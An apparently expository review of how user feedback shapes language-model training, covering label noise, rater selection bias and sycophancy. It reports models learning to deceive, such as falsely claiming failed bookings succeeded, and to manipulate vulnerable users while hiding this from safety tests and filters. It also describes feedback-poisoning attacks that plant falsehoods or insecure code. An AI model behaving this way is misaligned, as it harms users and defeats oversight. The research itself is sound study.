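$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)A-\varepsilon B}{1-2\varepsilon} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)B-\varepsilon A}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,A = A.$$

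The terms in $B$ cancel, which leaves the loss that clean data would have given. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. In the earlier DPO example, the chosen response doubled in probability, the rejected one halved, and the loss was 0.626. With the labels swapped, it would be 0.765. At a 20% flip rate, the corrected loss is 0.580 for a correct record and 0.811 for a flipped one, so the average is 0.8 × 0.580 + 0.2 × 0.811 = 0.626, the same as with clean data.

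The correction makes every pair change the weights more, including the flipped ones, without identifying which are wrong. It relies on the correct pairs outnumbering the flipped ones, so it still needs about 2.8 times as much data at a 20% flip rate.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss by flipping 40% of the labels and then training a small model to write positive film reviews. The model's average sentiment score was 0.99 out of 1, the same as with clean data, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. The task was easy and the flip rate was known. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) also used the true flip rate in the corrected loss when comparing methods, so such tests may overstate how well it works in practice.

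The rate of flipped labels in real feedback is unknown. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four rates on Anthropic's public dataset of chat preferences and got the best results with 10%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in the same dataset are wrong, as are 48% of those in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes. If 48% of the SHP labels were random flips, no model could agree with more than 52% of them, but *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), reports a reward model that agrees with about 74%. The 48% probably includes something other than random mistakes, such as real disagreement.

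The correction is also wrong if the flip rate varies by topic. Suppose the rate is 10% for cooking questions and 30% for tax questions, and the developer applies the average of 20% to both. A true 70% preference is then estimated as 77% for cooking and 63% for tax. For a cooking answer that 95% of users prefer, the estimate is 110%. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, the loss keeps pushing the model towards the preferred answer without limit.

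*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to solve this by training a classifier to estimate how likely each pair's label is to be flipped. But the estimate has to match the real pattern of errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels based on response length, so that shorter responses tended to win. Once 20% of the labels were flipped, a loss designed to handle noise did worse than ordinary DPO.

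### How much random flips hurt in practice

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how random errors in feedback affect language models. They treated a large reward model's labels as correct, corrupted between 5% and 50% of them, and used DPO to train a much smaller model to summarize and chat. Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the untrained model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

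This roughly fits the arithmetic, since raising the error rate from 20% to 30% removes a third of correct labels' lead over wrong ones, and raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it. Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise and found that they did similar harm. None of the three consistently favoured one kind of answer, so the result doesn't extend to errors that do.

The usual accuracy test can miss this damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset with up to half the labels swapped. Swapping 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers halved with 16% of labels swapped in one model, and with 33% swapped in a larger one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. If swapped labels reduce the recorded preference to 62%, the gap falls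 to 0.49. The better answer still scores higher, so accuracy hardly changes, but training pushes the policy towards it less strongly.

Heavy noise also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped. Swapping half the labels left nothing to learn from them, but the models still tended to score longer responses higher instead of scoring at random.

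Some subjects suffer more than others. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with half their labels replaced at random stayed good at judging safety but got noticeably worse at reasoning and difficult chat questions. (Replacing labels does less harm than swapping them, because in a choice between two answers half the random replacements are right.)

Human labels also contain errors that researchers did not add deliberately. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that a model disagreed with most, which made up 25% of Anthropic's dataset and 20% of a summarization dataset. The win rate after DPO rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on the first and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the second, so the reversals seem to have corrected more errors than they introduced.

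### Why some training tolerates many wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, models can improve even when many of the rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards for mathematics answers. The model still improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with clean rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that corrupting up to 20% of the rewards for programming tasks lowered the score by less than one point, and corrupting 30% lowered it by about two. The test had only 90 problems, so the real losses could be larger.

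Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong mathematics answers. An earlier model trained on it had done almost as well as one trained on correct answers, but they found that at least 16% of the answers were right. With these removed, training on the rest gave 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on clean data, and did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required format.

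Much of the conflict comes from differences in the kind of error. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the model writes 12 half the time and 15 the other half. GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts and learns from the differences between them.

| Error | Average reward for 12 | Average reward for 15 | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | To answer 12 |
| 40% of rewards flip at random | 0.6 | 0.4 | To answer 12, more slowly |
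| The answer key says 15 | 0 | 1 | To answer 15 |
| The answer key says 900 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Random flips average out over many attempts, but a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) subtracts the share of wrong answers that get a reward from the share of right answers that do. Training goes in the right direction if the difference is positive, and makes the model worse if it is negative. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates the last two rows of the table, calling a wrong label active if the model might produce that answer and inactive if it wouldn't. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers were active because they came from the model itself. During training the model earned far more reward on them than on correct answers, because it already tended to give them.

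The synthesis *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes the same distinction between random flips and labels that follow the model's own errors. It adds that longer training may not make up for random flips if training penalizes drift from the reference model. In the 12-or-15 problem with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, 40% flips shrink the reward gap from 1 to 0.2, and the best policy answers 12 only 88% of the time, instead of more than 99.99%.

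A model's tolerance for wrong labels also seems to depend on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also used the model's own most common wrong answers as labels. With up to 30% of problems mislabeled this way, results stayed close to those with clean data. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%. Qwen had seen far more mathematics before this stage, and a Llama model given extra mathematical text and worked solutions could also learn with 70% wrong answers. Training on noisy rewards may partly bring out skills that a model already has, which takes fewer correct labels than teaching new ones.

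The results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues describe a 3-point drop at 40% flips as robust, while Zhu and Kang describe a drop of just over 3% on the same benchmark, at 50% wrong answers, as destructive.

Zhu and Kang's experiment most relevant to user feedback used real human mistakes. They checked 600 database questions with human-written answers and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected set were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than those trained on the original. A method for correcting noisy rewards didn't reliably help, because the mistakes depended on the question. Users who accidentally press the wrong rating button introduce random errors, but a misconception shared by many users causes consistent errors on particular questions, like the wrong answers in this dataset.

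### Who leaves feedback

For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 29% had written comments. Daily users were more likely to rate answers, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both links were weak. Most comments were about performance or bugs, and social and ethical concerns were the least common motive. The survey's own sample was also skewed, because it recruited partly through AI forums and screened some participants for having given feedback. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35.

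People also tend to leave feedback when an answer is unusually good or, more often, bad. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a product whose ratings suggested that 34% of answers were satisfactory, when the corrected estimate was 83%. The 83% is also an estimate, but a raw average can clearly be far off.

The standard remedy is to weight each rating by one divided by the probability that a user of that type leaves a rating. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 coding chats and 10,000 cooking chats. Coders are satisfied 60% of the time and 10% of them leave a rating, while cooks are satisfied 90% of the time and 2% of them leave a rating. Coders then give 600 thumbs-up in 1,000 ratings and cooks give 180 in 200, so 65% of all ratings are positive. Counting each coder's rating 10 times and each cook's 50 times gives the true satisfaction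 rate of 75%.

Large weights make the result unstable. If only one user in a thousand responds, each rating counts a thousand times, and a few unusual people can change the total. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists this instability and the difficulty of estimating the chance of responding as the main problems with the method in recommendation systems.

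### When the answer affects who responds

Weighting by topic fails if users' chance of rating a chat depends on whether they were satisfied. Imagine 10,000 chats about travel in which 80% of users are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the log contains 160 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, or 44% approval. Topic weighting gives every travel rating the same weight, so approval stays at 44%. An assistant that satisfied only 44% of users, all equally likely to rate, could produce the same 360 ratings, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the log alone.

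Morandi and Viswanathan simulated two situations with 18 topics and a known satisfaction rate of 62.5%. When the chance of responding depended only on the topic, the weighted estimate was within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, the weighted estimate was off by about 25 points and the raw average was off by 36.

Adding assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond reduced the error to 8 points, with a wide uncertainty range of 38% to 72%. Morandi and Viswanathan say that any company can get these figures from its own feedback records. But the records show the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, not how many satisfied users stayed silent. The assumptions were also close to the response rates built into the simulation, so real results could be worse. Asking a random sample of users or annotators to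 judge conversations would give better evidence.

The effect on training is less severe, because training depends on which answers do better, not on the overall approval rate. If dissatisfied users are always five times as likely to respond, an answer that satisfies 80% of users appears to satisfy 44%, and one that satisfies 90% appears to satisfy 64%, so the order is still right. But a third answer might satisfy only 70% and be so polite that unhappy users are no more likely to respond than happy ones. Its recorded approval would be 70%, which would rank it above the other two.

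Implicit feedback has a similar problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that some answers are more likely than others to lead to an action such as copying. People copy code much more often than advice, so a model trained to get its answers copied may learn to give people code they didn't ask for.

### Averaging people who disagree

Even error-free feedback from a perfectly representative sample can lead to a bad answer for the people it represents. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives the example of students asking about college, a minority of whom have low incomes and care a lot about Pell Grants, US government grants for such students. Suppose 80 of 100 students slightly prefer an answer without a paragraph on the grants. Leaving it out makes the answer 1 point better for each of them and 10 points worse for each of the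 other 20.

The short answer wins 80 votes to 20, although it brings 80 points of benefit and 200 points of harm. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If the model starts out giving each answer half the time, it learns to mention the grants in 20% of its answers with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, and in about one in a million with $\beta = 0.1$.

This example assumes that everyone votes consistently. People with a mild preference may not, and how inconsistently they vote partly shows how much they care. If each student's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these benefits as the scores, the 80 students pick the short answer 73% of the time, and the other 20 almost never do. The short answer still wins, but with 58% of the votes instead of 80%. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves an upper limit on the average benefit that this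 kind of training can lose. The limit is higher when people choose more consistently.

With more than two answers, the majority can lose too. *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives an answer one point for every alternative they rank below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most people prefer blue.

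Asking users how much they prefer an answer would give more weight to the students who need the grants. But people use rating scales differently, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate.

A developer can also mistake disagreement for noise. If the developer corrects the 80–20 vote for 20% random flips, the corrected preference for the short answer is 100%, and the preference of the students who need the grants is lost. Asking the same people again later would help distinguish the two. Someone whose votes flip at random 20% of the time gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time, while the students who need the grants would vote the same way again.

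## Sincere feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour

Users can give their honest opinion, press the button they meant to press and agree with one another, yet still reward a bad answer. Someone who asks whether a quarrel was the other person's fault may be pleased to read that it was. Someone who asks which laptop to buy usually rates the advice before the laptop arrives. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight sees the agent's confirmation but not the error the booking system returned.

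### How people rate answers that take their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

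Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. It left them about one point surer that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported two of the experiments under the same title, with 1,604 people. In the experiment added since, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it higher than those who thought it came from an AI, but sycophancy swayed both groups about equally.

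In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is a reason to think the endorsing reply was worse. Nobody knows who was right in the real quarrels, so some of that approval may have been deserved. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. Each one either endorsed the user or disapproved, so people may have been marking down criticism rather than rewarding flattery.

The results in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) fit that explanation. Naveed and Fain instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first and disagree when appropriate, a second to be mildly agreeable, and a third to be strongly agreeable. A fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for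 the strongly agreeable one.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. The two agreeable versions did no better than the one without instructions. That version already sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral, so there may have been little to gain from more agreement.

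The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it disagreed, so participants may have disliked its tone. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately, and a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to the quality ratings. That makes tone a less likely explanation, although a machine-like style isn't the same as blunt disagreement. Naveed and Fain tested accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, so nobody in their study rated a wrong answer above a right one. Agreeable feedback also doesn't always do measurable harm. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's advice, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version of the model people used.

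People can recognize sycophancy when asked about it, but a thumbs-up button doesn't collect that judgement. In an experiment from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic bots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than the others, a very large difference.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A single rating does not distinguish between these reasons.

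Training can turn a small advantage in approval into a large change in behaviour. If users prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 55% of the time, a model that starts out giving each equally often will end up giving the flattering answer 88% of the time when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak ($\beta = 0.1$).

### Approval before and after the outcome

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied approval in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of these three risks. More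 than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare among the 1.5 million conversations, which came from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way of distorting beliefs. In some severe cases, users said that intelligence services were following them or that they had a divine mission, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

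To measure approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't just that people rate relationship advice higher than code. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the users never saw an alternative, so it is unclear whether they liked the troubling part or something else in the conversation.

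Approval was below average when users showed signs of having adopted the AI's moral judgments or acted on its advice against their own values. This is partly because the signs researchers used to identify these cases often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition". But approval stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs. They had no reason to complain, because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

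The log records a user's regret only if the user comes back to express it. Suppose someone gives a thumbs-up to a message the model drafted, sends it to a friend and loses the friendship. If they never reopen the chat, the developer sees only the thumbs-up.

The study compares different conversations, so it can't show people changing their minds about the same one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had the same people rate a chatbot twice. Participants shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn its features only from the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then found out whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The average rating of a chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. Models trained this way had learned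 to claim features that the products lacked.

### Training on users who can be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from misguided approval over many rounds of training. They used simulated users and a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Another copy of the same model played most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini rated the responses in one of the four settings. Each round had three steps:

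1. The current model talks to simulated users, who rate its responses.
2. The developer collects the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings.
3. KTO trains the model towards the first group and away from the second, and the new version starts the next round.

The simulated users responded well to harmful behaviour in all four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
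|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user doing it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

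In the booking setting, the model tried to use a booking tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. After training, it sometimes told them the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as though nothing had happened, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. KTO has no special way of searching for new strategies, so it must have learned from small differences among the model's ordinary responses. Williams and colleagues got similar results in early tests with a different training method, and problem behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

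Realistically, not every user of a therapy-style chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers reran that setting with a mixed population. Most users rated sound advice highly, and a minority could be swayed. The prompt included a short description of each user, which suggested that those in the minority were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent.

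Even when only 2% of users could be swayed, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others proper advice. This also happened when the users' descriptions didn't call them gullible, so the model could rely on other cues.

A model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 users out of 100, while one that encourages everyone pleases only the other two. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, so training rewards it for giving each group the response it likes.

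### Why the usual tests missed it

Suppose the model behaves badly with 90% of the users who can be swayed and with nobody else. If those users are 2% of all users, it behaves badly in 1.8% of conversations. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 40% chance of seeing no bad behaviour. The average rating doesn't reveal the problem either, because it rises as the model gets better at pleasing those users.

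Williams and colleagues also ran their trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even when all users had rewarded harmful behaviour in training, the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users had done so, the scores were no different from the original model's. The questions in these tests don't include the personal details that triggered the behaviour. In this respect the model resembled one with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, although nobody had planted this one.

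A developer could look for the problem by having a language model judge responses to the kinds of prompts used in training. This worked reasonably well for the therapy and political settings, where the harm was obvious, but often failed for bookings and advice, where the manipulation was subtler. Outside testers usually can't do this, because they don't have the training prompts.

The researchers also let one model reason in writing before replying. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training hadn't included any written reasoning. A reviewer reading this reasoning would sometimes find an open intention to deceive, but might also find a sincere-sounding argument that this particular person should have what they wanted.

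### Two remedies that fell short

One attempted remedy was to mix standard safety examples into every round of KTO. The examples came from two public datasets in which people compared safer and less safe responses. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting decreased only a little, although the model's scores on the public tests improved. The safety data seems to have taught the model to behave well in situations like the tests, with little effect on how it treated users who rewarded harmful behaviour. A developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

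The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a simple question about harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter let this through because it looked like ordinary concern. Such discouragement may be worse than the lie in one way, since a traveller without a ticket will eventually discover the lie but may never learn why the assistant advised against the trip.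 Cursor has also reported reward hacking in Composer, its coding agent, which learns from real users.

Filtering also failed when the judge could detect the harm. It removed most of the bad conversations about therapy and politics, but training on the borderline ones that remained still made the model consistently harmful. If a judge rejects open encouragement to use drugs but accepts a sympathetic remark about how much they help, training rewards that remark, and the next version of the model goes further towards encouraging drug use.

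GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards, and a better judge would probably catch more, but training would still favour whatever pleased users and got past the judge. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites newer remedies that add a reward against deception or use signals from a model's self-monitoring. A reward against deception should discourage false claims about a booking, but might not discourage the question about New York, which contains no false statement.

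### How far the results apply to real products

The simulated users may exaggerate the problem. The researchers decided in advance what they would reward, and they admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, because its users had good experiences after harmful choices. They didn't test real users, partly because encouraging real people to use drugs would have been unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from real annotators produced models that misled them about whether answers were correct. The stakes were lower in that study, and annotators are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about them.

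Real feedback is also much sparser than simulated feedback. At the rate Meta saw, a million messages would produce about 1,000 hearts. If the 2% of users who can be swayed react as often as everyone else, only 20 of those hearts would come from them. That may be too few for a model to learn to recognize these users. But a service that handles a billion messages would collect 20,000 hearts from them, and an assistant that remembers past conversations has plenty of personal details to use as cues.

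A thumbs-down usually marks a fault. In the booking setting, the user wanted a ticket and didn't get one. But training applies the thumbs-down to the message that admitted the failure. The model can't repair the booking tool, so it can only learn to stop admitting that the tool failed. A person who reads the complaint can fix the tool. Thumbs-up ratings are less useful for finding faults, because users may approve of a failure they don't know about. In Kongsilp's simulation, for example, customers thanked an agent for work it hadn't done.

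Companies also combine approval with other rewards, which can offset its effect. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model about as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. The reward model then picked the best reply from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering picks hardly changed as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured such replies. The other goals seem to have removed most of the preference for disempowering replies found in the raw thumbs ratings, without creating a preference against them.

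Not all the replies that count as disempowering are clearly bad. In one example, a tired user with a report to finish hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the AI to decide what to do next. One reply tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14, and many people would also prefer the first. The researchers also found that their grader was inconsistent, so the measured effects may be too large.

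Other rewards don't always offset approval, as Meta's heart-trained models and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

### Ratings that wait for the outcome

Liang and colleagues propose collecting ratings after the user has learned the outcome. They distinguish between two estimates of how useful an answer is:

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s)\big]$$

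$s$ is a possible state of the world, such as a television having 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user in that state. The first average uses the user's beliefs $b$ at the end of the conversation, and the second uses $P$, a separate estimate of what the world is actually like. A chatbot can raise the first average by changing what the user believes about the television, but doing so doesn't change $P$.

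Suppose the television doesn't have 8K resolution, and that buying a suitable one is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. If it lies and the customer is 90% sure the claim is true, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so immediate ratings favour the lie. Once the customer sees the television, they learn that the purchase is worth −1, so later ratings favour honesty.

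Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones to get training data would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who made a decision, learned about the outcome and then chose the better of two chatbot services. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 such choices for each task, and trained others on choices made before the outcome was revealed.

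They then compared one model of each kind in the shopping study, which had 200 human participants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The actual benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 for a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 gets 0.8. A company that had only the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

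The training also had a modest effect outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the version trained on later ratings scored 0.50.

Shopping suits this method because a product table shows whether a claim was true. If someone asks whether to leave their partner, though, a simulator can only guess how either choice would turn out. Liang and colleagues point out that a poor guess doesn't reward the chatbot for lying, since the guess doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. But a chatbot trained on poor guesses may still learn to give advice that is honest but bad.

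A company could ask real users again a week or a month later. Fewer people would answer, those who did might not be typical, and the model might have changed by then. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, but haven't tested this. For some products, companies can measure outcomes without asking users, as GitHub does when it counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

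Training on return visits could reward the same behaviour as training on immediate ratings, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to go back to the sycophantic chatbot. Later ratings also can't correct a mistake that the user never discovers. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs would probably still approve of the conversation a month later, unless something had changed their minds.

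## Deliberate manipulation of training through feedback

Some people rate responses dishonestly to change how the next version of a model responds to other users, which is called feedback poisoning. A company might want an assistant to recommend its products, or a criminal might want a coding assistant to write programs with an easily exploited weakness. An attacker's influence depends mainly on what they control.

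| Attacker | Controls | Doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Prompts and ratings | The wording of the answers |
| Data supplier | Whole preference pairs, including both responses and the verdict | How the developer trains on them |
| Operator of many accounts | Ratings or votes that seem to come from many people | The wording of the answers |

A user whose edits go into training falls between the first two rows, because the edited text is the user's own.

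### Tay and the spam reports

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack by a small group. Tay is weaker evidence about training than people often assume, because some of its worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to, which requires no learning.

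Gmail's spam filter is a closer match because it learns from users who mark messages as spam or "not spam". In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote that spammers had reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Using ratings to make a chatbot repeat a particular false claim is harder than changing a filter's yes-or-no verdict, because a rating contains no text.

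### Teaching a falsehood through ratings alone

An ordinary user can't write the model's answers, but the answers vary, and the user's prompts affect what the model is likely to write. If an attacker approves of the false answers and disapproves of the true ones, training makes the false ones more probable. Some of that change can carry over to other people's questions.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this on two open 7-billion-parameter models and reported their main results for one, Zephyr-7B. They built a set of 2,000 rated responses. A tenth simulated feedback from a malicious user, and the rest came from a public preference dataset and represented all other users. They then trained the model on this set with KTO.

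In one experiment the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. Before training, the model picked the false description in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from about 34% to 81%. In a third experiment the attacker approved of code that skips a standard security check on web connections, and the model then wrote such code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who relied on that test would not have detected the manipulation.

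The multiple-choice results look stronger than they are, because a model that had merely become unsure would pick the false one of two options about half the time. The 51% result could mean that training made the model doubt its original answer without making it believe the new one. The 65% and 81% results are harder to explain this way.

The false claims mostly did not appear in the model's answers to open-ended questions, which are a better guide to what other users would see. When Hillel and colleagues asked directly about the animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even after training on up to 5,000 examples, of which as many as 40% were malicious. It gave the false answer 16% of the time in a preliminary test where half of the 10,000 examples were malicious, but few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

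The insecure code probably spread more easily than the claim about the animal because the model could already write both secure and insecure code, so training only had to change which one it produced. The claim about the animal contradicted what the model had learned before. If this explanation is right, false ratings can change a model's habits and defaults more easily than the facts it has learned.

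The effect was also much smaller with DPO. Hillel and colleagues call it comparable to the effect with KTO, but they report 11% for the multiple-choice questions about the animal and 5% for the open-ended ones. Their wording doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either would be far below 51%.

The researchers didn't filter the feedback, although 200 ratings about one unheard-of animal would stand out in most logs. They also didn't train a large commercial model. They did test whether an attacker could get GPT-5 to write the false statements that the attacker would then approve, and it wrote them 43% of the time. Better instruction-following therefore doesn't prevent that step, but the test didn't measure how training on the ratings would affect such a model.

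Some companies use ratings less directly. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* uses predicted thumbs-up only to help rank candidate responses, so a false rating can change the ranking only if it changes the prediction and the prediction outweighs the other scores.

### Attackers who supply whole preference pairs

Attackers who write the responses as well as the ratings don't have to wait for the model to produce the text they need. They can get their data into training through public preference datasets, which developers often use.

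Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative tone. They added pairs of responses in which the one marked as better mentioned the name in that tone. They added 3,500 pairs (1% of the data) to SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to part of Anthropic's chat dataset.

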